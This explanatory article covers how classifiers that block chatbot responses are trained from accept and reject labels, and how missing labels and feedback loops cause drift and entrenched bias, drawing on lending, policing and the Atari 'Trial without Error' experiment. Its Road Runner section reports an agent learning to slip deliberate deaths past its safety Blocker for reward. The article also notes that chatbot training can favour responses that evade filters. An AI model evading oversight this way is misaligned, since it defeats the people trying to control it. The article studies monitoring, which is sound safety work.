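# Training a classifier on accept and reject decisions to block AI responses, and how the feedback loop can drift or entrench bias

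## How accept and reject decisions become a blocking classifier

A blocking classifier is a model that checks another model's responses and stops those that a reviewer would probably reject. Companies that run chatbots put these classifiers between the language model and the user, as a second safeguard behind the model's own training. The classifier learns from earlier responses that a person or another model has accepted or rejected, rather than working from a list of forbidden words.

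Once the classifier is running, people don't see the responses it blocks, so they can't judge them. The next version therefore trains on data that the current version has filtered.

### One response, from draft to training example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The language model drafts a reply that names bleach and ammonia and describes the gas they give off. Before the user sees it, the classifier reads the prompt and the draft and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reviewer would reject the draft. If this score is above a threshold set by the operator, say 0.5, the system withholds the draft, and the user gets a refusal or an answer from elsewhere. Otherwise, the reply goes out. On Claude Fable 5, the system re-routes blocked requests to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).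 Some classifiers read the response as the model writes it. Li, Sheng and colleagues built one in *From Judgment to Interference* that needs, on average, the first 18% of a response.

The user may then press a thumbs-down button, or a reviewer may open the conversation from a queue and judge the reply. Often nobody judges a blocked reply, so its label is missing. The operator stores the prompt, response and judgement as one training example $(p, r, y)$, where $y = 1$ means reject and $y = 0$ means accept.

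Each training example should include the response because the prompt is a poor guide to what a model will write. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another model judge the answers. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 answers were judged harmful. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to give a harmful answer, only 18 did so for all seven.

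Training adjusts the classifier's internal parameters $\theta$ until its scores $s_\theta(p, r)$ fit the labels. The usual measure of misfit over $N$ examples is the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log s_\theta(p_i, r_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1 - s_\theta(p_i, r_i)\big)\Big]$$

Only one of the two terms counts for any one example. If a reviewer rejected a response and the classifier gave it a score of 0.9, the example adds about 0.11 to the sum. If the classifier gave it 0.1, the example adds 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore add the most. This is useful when the labels are right, but when a label is wrong, training pushes hardest on examples the classifier had scored correctly. The formula measures how well the classifier predicts reviewers' decisions, whatever their reasons, and has no term for harm.

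The same decisions can also train the responding model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, developers use people's preferences to change what the model writes. BlueDot Impact, which offers courses on AI, distinguishes such methods, which act during training, from filters, which act when the model is used. A blocking classifier doesn't change the model, so it has to catch a bad reply every time the model drafts it. A classifier that only blocks also can't repair a reply, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer a risky question in safe, general terms when an outright refusal would be too blunt.

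Companies both monitor a model's responses and train the model itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and, separately, flagged outputs that can lead the company to update its reward models, which grade responses during training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. The two interfere with each other, though, because after a company retrains its responding model, the classifier has to judge responses from a different model than the one it was trained on.

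### Choosing the threshold

A false positive is a harmless response that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Lowering the threshold buys fewer false negatives at the price of more false positives, so the right setting depends on how bad each error is. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. If the score $s$ is an accurate probability, blocking has an expected cost of $(1-s)\,c_{FP}$ and showing the response has an expected cost of $s\,c_{FN}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

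$$s \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

Ling and Sheng (2008) give the rule in this form in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01, and the operator should block even a response that is 98% likely to be harmless. Such decisions are ordinary in other fields. Elkan (2001), whose theory Ling and Sheng draw on, notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives, but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It has since reduced the safety margin.

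The formula has two weak points. Nobody can reliably quantify the harm of a dangerous answer or of withholding a useful one. The score also has to be an accurate probability for the traffic in question, and it seldom is right after training. Harmful examples are rare, so developers often repeat them or drop some of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues tested both methods, with harmful examples making up 20% of the mixture. A classifier trained on such a mixture gives scores that fit the mixture rather than the traffic.

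Elkan worked out how to correct a classifier's score when the share of harmful responses in real traffic differs from that in the training set. The correction multiplies the odds implied by the score by the ratio of the true odds of harm to the odds in the training set. For example, a classifier trained on a set that was half harmful might give a response a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If one response in a thousand is harmful in real traffic, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of under 1%. The correction holds only if harmful and harmless responses each look as they did in training and only their shares have changed.

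Developers often tune the threshold on labelled data without weighing the consequences of each kind of error. Mishra and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced the share of harmful examples caught with the share of flags that were correct, using examples held back from training. Another method is to cap the false-positive rate. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) set their classifier for reviewing logged conversations at the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of safe items. At that threshold, the classifier caught 93.2% of harmful responses. They advise teams to choose the threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations, since false-positive rates in live use may differ from those on a benchmark.

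Changing the threshold alone can substantially change what a classifier flags. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes two releases of a small Polish-language classifier trained on labels from volunteers. The releases differ only in their threshold, which was changed because the first release was too quick to flag anything about crime. In the smaller version of the model, the change raised the share of flags that were correct on real user prompts from 67% to 78%. However, on a test set made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, the share it caught fell from 70% to 56%.

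### When harm is rare, most blocks can be wrong

A false-positive rate of 5% may be tolerable for a review queue, but a classifier that blocked responses at that rate would withhold about 50,000 harmless responses in a million mostly harmless ones. Even a much lower rate can cause many wrongful blocks. If 1,000 of the million responses were harmful, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly blocked only 0.5% of the rest would block 900 harmful responses and about 5,000 harmless ones.

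| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 5,895 blocks, 900 are right, which gives the classifier a precision of about 15%. Precision is this low even though the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.5% of harmless responses, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. Catching all 1,000 harmful responses would raise precision to only 17%, while cutting the wrongful blocks from 0.5% to 0.1% of harmless responses would raise it to 47.4%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same 47.4% for a defence against deception at this base rate, meaning the share of harmful cases in the traffic. At a base rate of 3.66%, as in Mishra and colleagues' corpus, the original classifier would be right in 87% of its blocks.

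The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented but plausible, since OpenAI calls conversations that show psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". The effect has also been measured. Wróbel and colleagues ran several classifiers on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open model from Meta, flagged about 11% of them, and human annotators agreed with 13.6% of those flags. These were prompts rather than responses, and the language probably contributed to the low agreement. Such classifiers can still do well in published tests. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish classifier, explains why. One of its test sets is 43.7% harmful and another is entirely harmful, so a classifier that flags freely scores well on them but drops to single-digit precision on real traffic.

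A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless material it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector scored well on the standard measure of ranking attacks above harmless runs, yet it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. It flagged 12% of the ordinary harmless runs and 39% of the difficult ones. A single false-positive rate averages over these differences, so a user whose ordinary questions resemble the difficult cases will face the higher rate.

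A classifier with low precision can still be worth using. In the worked example, blocking is worthwhile if a miss does more than about five and a half times the damage of a wrongful block, which few people would dispute for instructions on building a weapon. But the same blocks make bad training data if nobody reviews them. An operator who labeled each one a reject would add 5,895 reject labels to the next training set, and 85% of them would be wrong.

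### Where labels come from and how they go wrong

The accept and reject labels come from several sources. An overseer can judge each of a system's actions as it happens, as a person did with game-playing agents in a 2017 experiment on Atari games. Paid reviewers label batches of text using written instructions. Staff label real conversations taken from production traffic. Users also produce labels, often without realizing it, when they approve an action, complain, or press a thumbs-down button.

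Other models now do much of the labelling. Ovalle and colleagues had a jury of language models label 60,361 records. On a sample, the jury matched the majority of three human annotators for 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Li and colleagues labelled newly generated responses by a majority vote of three existing moderation systems, so any mistake shared by two of them enters the new training set as a correct label.

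Label noise means accept or reject labels that are wrong. It can be random, as when someone's thumb slips, or systematic, as when thousands of people mark newsletters as spam because unsubscribing is too much bother. Random errors partly cancel out over a large training set, but a classifier learns a systematic error as if it were the rule. Both kinds are worse when harm is rare. If 1% of labels flip at random and one response in a thousand is harmful, about nine in ten reject labels will be on harmless responses. Careful people also disagree. When two annotators judged the same 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues, one marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.6% of all pairs, but of the 171 pairs that at least one of them marked as harmful, both marked only 93. Wróbel and colleagues treat disagreement as information about how ambiguous a text is, rather than as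 noise, and trained Bielik Guard on the percentage of volunteers who objected to each text. These percentages preserve the disagreement, but they cannot correct a prejudice that most of the volunteers share.

Distribution shift is a difference between the responses a classifier learned from and those it meets in use. The base rate of harmful responses may change, which Elkan's correction can account for if the new rate is known. The responses themselves may also change, as users raise new topics or attackers find new wordings, and adjusting the classifier's scores won't fix that. Replacing the model that writes the responses can cause both changes at once. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the share of harmful answers to the same prompts ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for one Gemma model. An operator who replaced that Qwen model with that Gemma model would send the classifier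 about four times as many harmful answers, even if users behaved the same.

The feedback loop is the cycle in which a classifier's decisions shape the training data for its next version. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team. When a classifier flags a conversation, it can therefore help determine its successor's training data. The loop can cause drift, a gradual change in what the classifier blocks that nobody decided on. An unfair pattern of blocking can also survive or grow because the loop keeps producing data that agrees with it, which is called entrenched bias. If the classifier wrongly blocks replies about cleaning products, few such replies reach a user who could approve them, and the next training set holds little evidence that they were harmless.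 A loop can also correct mistakes. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier after rewriting the rules behind it and asking experts inside and outside the company for comment, but this correction began when people reviewed what the classifier was blocking and decided that some of it should be allowed.

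## What happens when blocked responses are never judged again

Missing labels are also a problem for spam filters, banks and courts, and most of the theory comes from research on them.

### Learning from one side only

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a learner that finds out whether a case was good only if it accepts the case. For example, someone might guess from the outside whether each apple is good, taste the ones that seem good, and throw away the rest. This person may bite into a rotten apple or discard a good one, but will notice only the first mistake. A blocking classifier is in the same position if people judge only the responses it shows. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example, since users often don't check the messages a filter has put aside.

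The lost feedback has a price, and it can be worked out. Take a learning algorithm that, when it sees every label, wrongly accepts at most $M_a$ cases and wrongly rejects at most $M_r$. Long and colleagues showed how to convert it into an algorithm for one-sided feedback whose expected number of mistakes over $T$ cases is at most

$$M_a + 2\sqrt{T M_r}$$

If both limits are 10, the original algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes, however long it runs. The converted one makes at most about 640 mistakes in 10,000 cases and 6,300 in a million. Its error rate falls, but its total keeps growing because it must keep accepting some cases it predicts are bad to check those predictions. Even these figures assume that the labels contain no noise and that some rule available to the algorithm gets every case right.

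The amount of checking a classifier can't avoid depends on which kinds of response are harmful. If exactly one of a great many kinds is harmful, the classifier can show everything until it meets that kind and then block it, making only one mistake. If exactly one kind is harmless, the classifier has to keep trying kinds it would rather block, and Raman and colleagues prove that its mistakes then grow with the square root of $T$. If the classifier could see every label, including those of blocked responses, one mistake would be enough in either case. Learning is therefore harder for a system that starts by blocking nearly everything than for one that starts by showing nearly everything, although blocking may be the safer way to start.

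Later work has changed how the learner checks cases more than it has reduced the number of mistakes. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a widely applicable algorithm that checks without random choices. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that chooses which case to take next, as a company chooses which applicants to interview. Choosing helps with some problems, but their theorem implies that when the learner is searching for a single harmless kind, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

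Missing labels also make it hard to tell whether a new classifier is better than the old one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this difficulty. Its main example is bail, where a defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge releases them, so the records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved. The released defendants are not a random sample either, since judges choose them, sometimes for reasons that aren't in the files. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the same problem while consulting for a company that made small loans. Repayment records could show whether a model was right to reject applicants whom loan officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve applicants they had refused, because those loans were never made.

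An operator can test a stricter blocking classifier on old labels, but not a more lenient one. If the new version would show 1,000 responses that the old one blocked, anything from none to all of them may be harmful, and more data collected under the old classifier won't narrow the range. Lakkaraju and colleagues get round this problem in bail decisions with a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, then counts those the model rates riskiest as detained until the model is as strict as another judge, so that the two failure rates can be compared. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to loosen the threshold on a slice of traffic, which means showing users more harmful responses.

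### How a few unlucky labels can block a topic for good

Chance alone is enough to produce a lasting error. Suppose that a chatbot produces many kinds of response and that each kind is harmful 5% of the time. Reviewers label 20 examples of each, and the operator blocks any kind whose share of rejections exceeds 10%. None of the kinds deserves blocking under this rule, but small samples vary:

| Rejections in the first 20 | Share of kinds | Estimated rate | Outcome |
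|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0% | Shown |
| 1 | 37.7% | 5% | Shown |
| 2 | 18.9% | 10% | Shown |
| 3 | 6.0% | 15% | Blocked |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 20% or more | Blocked |

About 7.5% of the kinds of response get three or more rejections in their first 20 labels, and the classifier blocks them. If people judge only what users see, these kinds never get another label, so a kind with an estimated rejection rate of 15% keeps that estimate for as long as the system runs.

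Wrongly showing a kind of response is a mistake that corrects itself. A kind that is harmful 20% of the time has about a 21% chance of drawing two or fewer rejections, and the operator will then show it. But showing it produces more labels. After another 100, the estimate will probably be around 17% or 18%, and the operator will block it. The errors therefore don't cancel out, because over time the system corrects the kinds it wrongly showed but keeps blocking the ones it wrongly blocked.

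The filter also blocks more harmless kinds of response over time. If the operator recalculates after a second batch of 20 labels, another 2.1% of the original kinds cross the blocking threshold by chance, and 0.8% more do so after a third. By then more than one kind in ten is blocked permanently. Frequent updates make this worse because they give each harmless kind more chances to be blocked after an unlucky batch, and a blocked kind gets no new labels that could correct the mistake.

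If reviewers judge 20 responses of every blocked kind each week, whether or not users saw them, a kind that began with 3 rejections in 20 will on average have 4 in 40 (10%) after one week and 5 in 60 (8.3%) after two. By chance, about 14% of such kinds will still be above the 10% line after the second week, but none will stay there permanently. With 1,000 kinds, the first week takes about 1,500 judgements. The operator also has to pay for judging the kinds that deserve to be blocked, since nobody knows in advance which they are.

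The example treats each kind separately, but a real classifier generalizes, so labels on replies about storing medicines might correct its scores for replies about cleaning products. Generalizing can also make errors worse, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show with a very small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In terms of loans, a bank has two groups of applicants, and everyone in both would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which raises one group's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. The bank accepts only the favoured group, a tenth of the applicants. Training on everybody would set the number to zero, favouring neither group. Training only on accepted applicants pushes the number as high as it will go, so the model rejects the other nine tenths with the greatest confidence despite having no data on them. This happens even though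 the applicants stay the same and every label is correct. The model is unrealistically crude, since it cannot represent the fact that everybody repays, but the example shows that retraining is not guaranteed to correct such errors.

### When reviewers look where they have looked before

Some operators instead collect labels by having people judge the responses the classifier flags. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar loop in software that decides where to send police. Its model has one officer, two areas, and an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The model makes an assumption favourable to the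 software, which is that the officer finds crime at its true rate in either area.

The number of balls reflects both how much crime an area has and how often the officer has been there. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on early luck, and the software never detects that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate, although a split in proportion to crime would be 48 to 52.

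With rates this close, the shift takes a very long time. The smaller count grows roughly as the 10/11th power of the larger one, so moving from an even split to nine visits in ten would take a 30-billion-fold increase in recorded crime. The shift happens far sooner if the software discards old records, because each new record makes up more of the total. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn on estimates of drug use in Oakland, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed after every round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the officer was going only to the busier of two areas, which should have received 56.7% of the visits. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officer goes, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

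A review queue can behave like the urn. Suppose an operator assigns reviewers to topics in proportion to past rejections. Reviewers will find more rejections in the topics where they spend more time, so the operator will assign them to those topics again. Flags on Wikipedia edits steer volunteers' attention in a similar way. The suspected topic in the queue gets too many labels and the others too few, whereas in the example of the 20 labels, a blocked topic got no more labels at all.

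Ensign and colleagues' correction is to throw records away. If the officer spends 90% of days in area A, the software should drop 90% of the crimes found there, and only 10% of those found in area B. In the urn this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. Let $x$ be the share of balls for area A, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the two crime rates. The chance of adding a ball for each area is then

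$$x\,\lambda_A(1-x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so new balls arrive in proportion to the true rates. The correction doesn't require access to the prediction software's internals. When the researchers applied it to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, the predictions were still noisy but moved around the right values instead of fluctuating wildly.

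The sampling correction depends on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise. For a blocking classifier, the equivalent assumption would be that reviewers are equally fair on every topic and to every group of users. If they reject harmless slang more often than harmless standard English, the classifier will learn that bias even with corrected sampling.

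### When the classifier supplies its own labels

An operator might also record every blocked response as a reject without asking anyone, so that the classifier trains on its own decisions. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far bias can grow under such an arrangement. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the current model labels $k$ more. The next model trains on everything collected so far. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a model's labels can differ in bias from the data it trained on. Then, after any number of rounds, the bias differs from that of the original human labels by at most

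$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The multiplier is 2 if people supply half of the new labels, 5 if they supply a fifth, and 100 if they supply a hundredth. At 100, the guarantee is usually too weak to be useful, and if people supply no labels there is no guarantee.

The size of $\delta$ depends largely on what the model does when it is unsure. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of healthcare workers in which nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses, and training data in which two thirds are nurses. A model that always picks the likelier answer labels all of them nurses, which raises the share of nurses in the next dataset. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time is often wrong about individuals but keeps the proportion the same. A classifier with a threshold behaves like the first model. If replies about a drug are harmful 60% of the time and the threshold is 0.5, it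 may block all of them, and an operator who files every block as a reject raises the recorded rate of harmful replies from 60% to 100%. Storing the score itself, or drawing the label at random with that probability, would avoid this distortion but wouldn't correct a score that was wrong to begin with.

The experiments fit the theory fairly well. In an image set that was half dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model supplied four fifths of the new labels. Accuracy also improved, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the rise. A second experiment used photographs of activities, such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. This rose to 97% after 16 rounds, and still reached 95% when people supplied half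 of the new labels. Human labels made little difference because the model overpredicted "female" so much from the start.

Among other things, the bound assumes that the mix of inputs never changes and that people label a fair sample of it. If people judge only the responses that get through, the sample leaves out everything the classifier blocks, and the bound no longer applies. Getting labels for blocked responses requires reviewing those responses. *NOVA* (2026), a more general analysis of retraining, reaches a compatible result. Tying each round to a fixed base of data stops the loop from running away, but doesn't extend the loop to anything the base left out.

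### Ways of getting the missing labels

The most direct remedy is random exploration, in which the system shows a few of the responses it would normally block and records how people react. STAP, one of Long and colleagues' algorithms, does this by tasting a random selection of the apples it would have skipped. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) adapted STAP for a model that decides when to ask an expert for help. Some actions were much more common than others, so the method had to count errors separately for each action and ask more often where the imbalance was large. A single exploration rate for a whole chatbot would have a similar problem, because most of the checks would go to the topics the classifier blocks most.

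Exploration is useful, but it also exposes users to harmful responses. In the earlier example of a million responses, the classifier blocked 5,895, of which 900 were harmful. Showing users a random 1% of the blocked responses would expose them to about 59, including nine harmful ones. That may be acceptable if the harmful responses are only rude, but not if they explain how to make a weapon.

An operator can reduce the harm by exploring where the classifier's estimates are uncertain. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes Thompson sampling as a standard method for such problems. The method draws one plausible estimate at random from those that fit the data, then acts as if it were true. Take the kind of response with 3 rejections in 20. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there is now about a 15% chance that its true rate is below 10%, so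 the method would show it, and let it be judged again, about 15% of the time. For a kind with 10 rejections in 20, the chance is around one in a million, so it would almost always stay blocked. The exact calculation is impractical for large neural networks, and an approximation that understates the uncertainty would stop exploring too soon.

*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) proposes a way to learn from uncertain cases while limiting the harm of accepting them. It argues against an earlier proposal to accept everyone in the first rounds, since no bank would take a year of heavy losses to get better data. Its method classifies cases as usual if their outcomes have been seen often enough. It accepts only some of the others, so that the expected share of bad cases among those accepted stays under a cap. On two standard datasets, one on income and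 one on credit, the method accepted more of the deserving people in every group, with slightly lower overall performance. For AI responses, a low cap would slow learning about the kinds that are most often harmful.

The training data will hold too few of the kinds of response that the operator checks less often, and weighting corrects for this. If a blocked response had a 5% chance of being checked, it counts 20 times in training; if a shown response had a 50% chance, it counts twice. Ensign and colleagues apply the same idea in reverse by discarding records. Weighting requires the operator to log each response's chance of being checked at the time of selection. It also magnifies errors, since one careless judgement on a response with a weight of 20 affects training as much as 20 such judgements on responses with a weight of 1. Weighting can't correct for responses that had no chance of being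 checked.

When nobody has checked the rejected material, some methods can partly make up for the missing labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling them in where experts consistently make the same decision, provided that their agreement reflects expertise. A classifier's decisions are also consistent, but that isn't evidence of expertise. Valdrighi and colleagues instead train a model to perform well under the worst plausible labels. In their lending simulation, this worked almost as well as having every label, but the operator needs to know roughly how often rejected cases are good. If that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the method can guarantee little.

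Exploration also raises a fairness question because it affects whose blocked responses are reconsidered. Keswani and colleagues let the operator impose fairness rules on both parts of their method, such as similar acceptance rates across groups. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) applies fairness to individuals. A panel of auditors examines each batch and objects if two cases that seem alike had very different chances of acceptance. The operator chooses how many auditors must object for the objection to count, from one to all of them. These rules can reduce accuracy somewhat.

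### Judging a blocked response without showing it

Almost all of this theory assumes that the decision-maker must take a risk to learn the outcome. A bank can't see whether a loan would be repaid without making it, and police can't discover a crime on a street they didn't visit. But a blocked response already exists as text, so a reviewer can judge whether it should have been sent while the user still gets the refusal. Labelling it mostly takes the reviewer's time, and the nine harmful responses in the example above reach a reviewer rather than nine users. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues study a similar setting in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, where the label arrives only when the system declines to decide and hands the case to a more resource-intensive process.

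This makes it possible to take an audit sample, in which reviewers judge randomly chosen blocked and allowed responses without seeing the classifier's decision. A reviewer who knows that a response was blocked may look for reasons to justify the block. In the example of a million responses, 300 judgements on blocked responses would show that about 85% of the blocks were wrong, give or take four percentage points. Random sampling is much less practical for finding harm among the allowed responses, because only 100 of the 994,105 were harmful. A random 300 would almost certainly contain none, and finding ten would take about 100,000 judgements.

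An operator who wants answers for each topic quickly runs out of reviewer time. Spreading 300 judgements over 100 topics leaves three per topic, fewer than the 20 that misled the operator in the example above. Some topics also need reviewers who know biology or a particular dialect. Having another model review the response, or having the responding model assess its own draft, costs much less, but either model may share the classifier's mistakes. Classifiers that stop a response partway through, like Li and colleagues', leave the reviewer only a fragment, so the operator has to let the model finish the draft without showing it to the user.

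A reviewer's judgement also can't fully stand in for the outcome, because the text doesn't show what the user would have done with it. Feedback on allowed responses is uneven too. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) point out that people react to some content much more often than to other content of equal value, and prove that learning systems may favour or neglect the content that gets more reactions as a result. A user who asked for something dangerous and got it is unlikely to complain. People who keep getting refusals may stop asking, which leaves fewer responses to audit.

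Privacy is the other limit on reviewing blocked conversations at random. These conversations are likely to include questions about illness, sex, drugs and crime, and reviewers would be reading the private messages of people who mostly did nothing wrong. An operator can remove names, delete records early or let users opt out of review. Each protection removes information that the audit needs, and if people with embarrassing medical questions opt out more than others, wrongful blocks on those questions will again go unjudged.

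## A human overseer replaced by a classifier in Atari games

Researchers tested an early blocking classifier in video games, where they could count every failure and didn't have to handle users' private messages. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block the dangerous moves of a program that was learning to play, then trained a neural network to imitate those blocks and replace the person. The setup resembles a chatbot with a filter, except that the network judged game actions, such as moving a paddle down, instead of text.

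The program, or agent, used reinforcement learning, trying actions and learning to repeat those that earned points. Such an agent usually learns that an action is disastrous only by taking it. Saunders and colleagues wanted it to learn without a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as an action that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Hitting a pedestrian would be a catastrophe for a self-driving car, whereas driving very slowly would be tolerable while it learns.

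### How the Blocker took over

For about 4.5 hours, Saunders or Sastry watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. At every step, the overseer saw the screen and the action the agent was about to take. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. The software recorded each screen, the proposed action, and whether the overseer blocked the action.

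The researchers then paused the game and trained an image-recognition network, which they called the Blocker, on these records using the cross-entropy loss. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed and nobody watching.

A missed catastrophe was far worse than a wrongful block, so the threshold had to be low. Saunders and colleagues start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raise it until the agent can learn the game. They don't assign a weight to each kind of error. Their method shows how much blocking still lets the agent learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting threshold catches every catastrophe.

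The overseers made mistakes, so the researchers cleaned the labels by hand for Space Invaders and Road Runner. They reviewed episodes and looked up individual frames where the Blocker's output differed from the recorded label. Checking these differences saves time, but it can't reveal a mistake that the Blocker has learned to repeat.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
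|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | Another action chosen by the agent | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

The researchers chose only catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. An operator can withhold a single chatbot reply just before the user sees it, but harm that builds up over a long conversation is harder to stop this way.

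In Space Invaders, the overseer distorted the training data by blocking actions. The agent started on the left and received penalties for shooting the left barrier, so it stayed to the left of it. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the overseer had no examples to label there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

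### What blocking achieved that penalties did not

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate fiftyfold, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames.

The researchers also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause one, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, it gets no new experience of them, and further training gradually erases the earlier learning. One trained agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The Blocker didn't forget, because its training was over. A blocking classifier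 that an operator keeps retraining on recent responses could forget in a similar way if old examples of harm drop out of its data.

Penalties also teach an agent only what to avoid. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander that an overseer stopped whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to prevent these stops learned to stay away from the ground. The Atari agents still had a reason to play because they could earn points, but a chatbot trained only to avoid blocks might refuse every request.

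### How the agent got past the Blocker in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player's bird. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on Level 2. The scoring therefore rewarded deaths that the Blocker was supposed to prevent, and agents in earlier research had learned to die deliberately to exploit this.

An early version of the Blocker kept deaths low for most of training, but after 16 million frames they rose to almost the rate of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably let these deaths through because the corner looked different from the rest of the screen.

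The agent could find this gap without understanding the Blocker because it tried actions partly at random, receiving a penalty when the Blocker stopped a death and extra points when a well-timed death got through. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 ways of dying equally often and the Blocker recognizes 999 of them. At first, the Blocker misses 0.1% of the attempts. If training then eliminates the 999 ways that bring penalties and keeps the one that brings points, the Blocker misses every attempt, even though it hasn't changed. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, meaning inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

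The distribution shift therefore came from the system that the Blocker was overseeing. Elkan's correction for a changed base rate can't repair this, and a held-out test wouldn't reveal it if its examples came from the same early hours of play. People who look for gaps in a chatbot's filter create a similar shift on purpose. Training a chatbot on the classifier's decisions can also create one, even without users, because the training favours responses that earn a high reward and escape the classifier.

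The researchers repaired the Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames and then retraining it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They don't mention adding new examples of the corner, so label noise had probably contributed to the failure along with the unfamiliar position, but the experiment can't separate the two. The repair was quick partly because the game records every death.

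### Why the Pong Blocker held up

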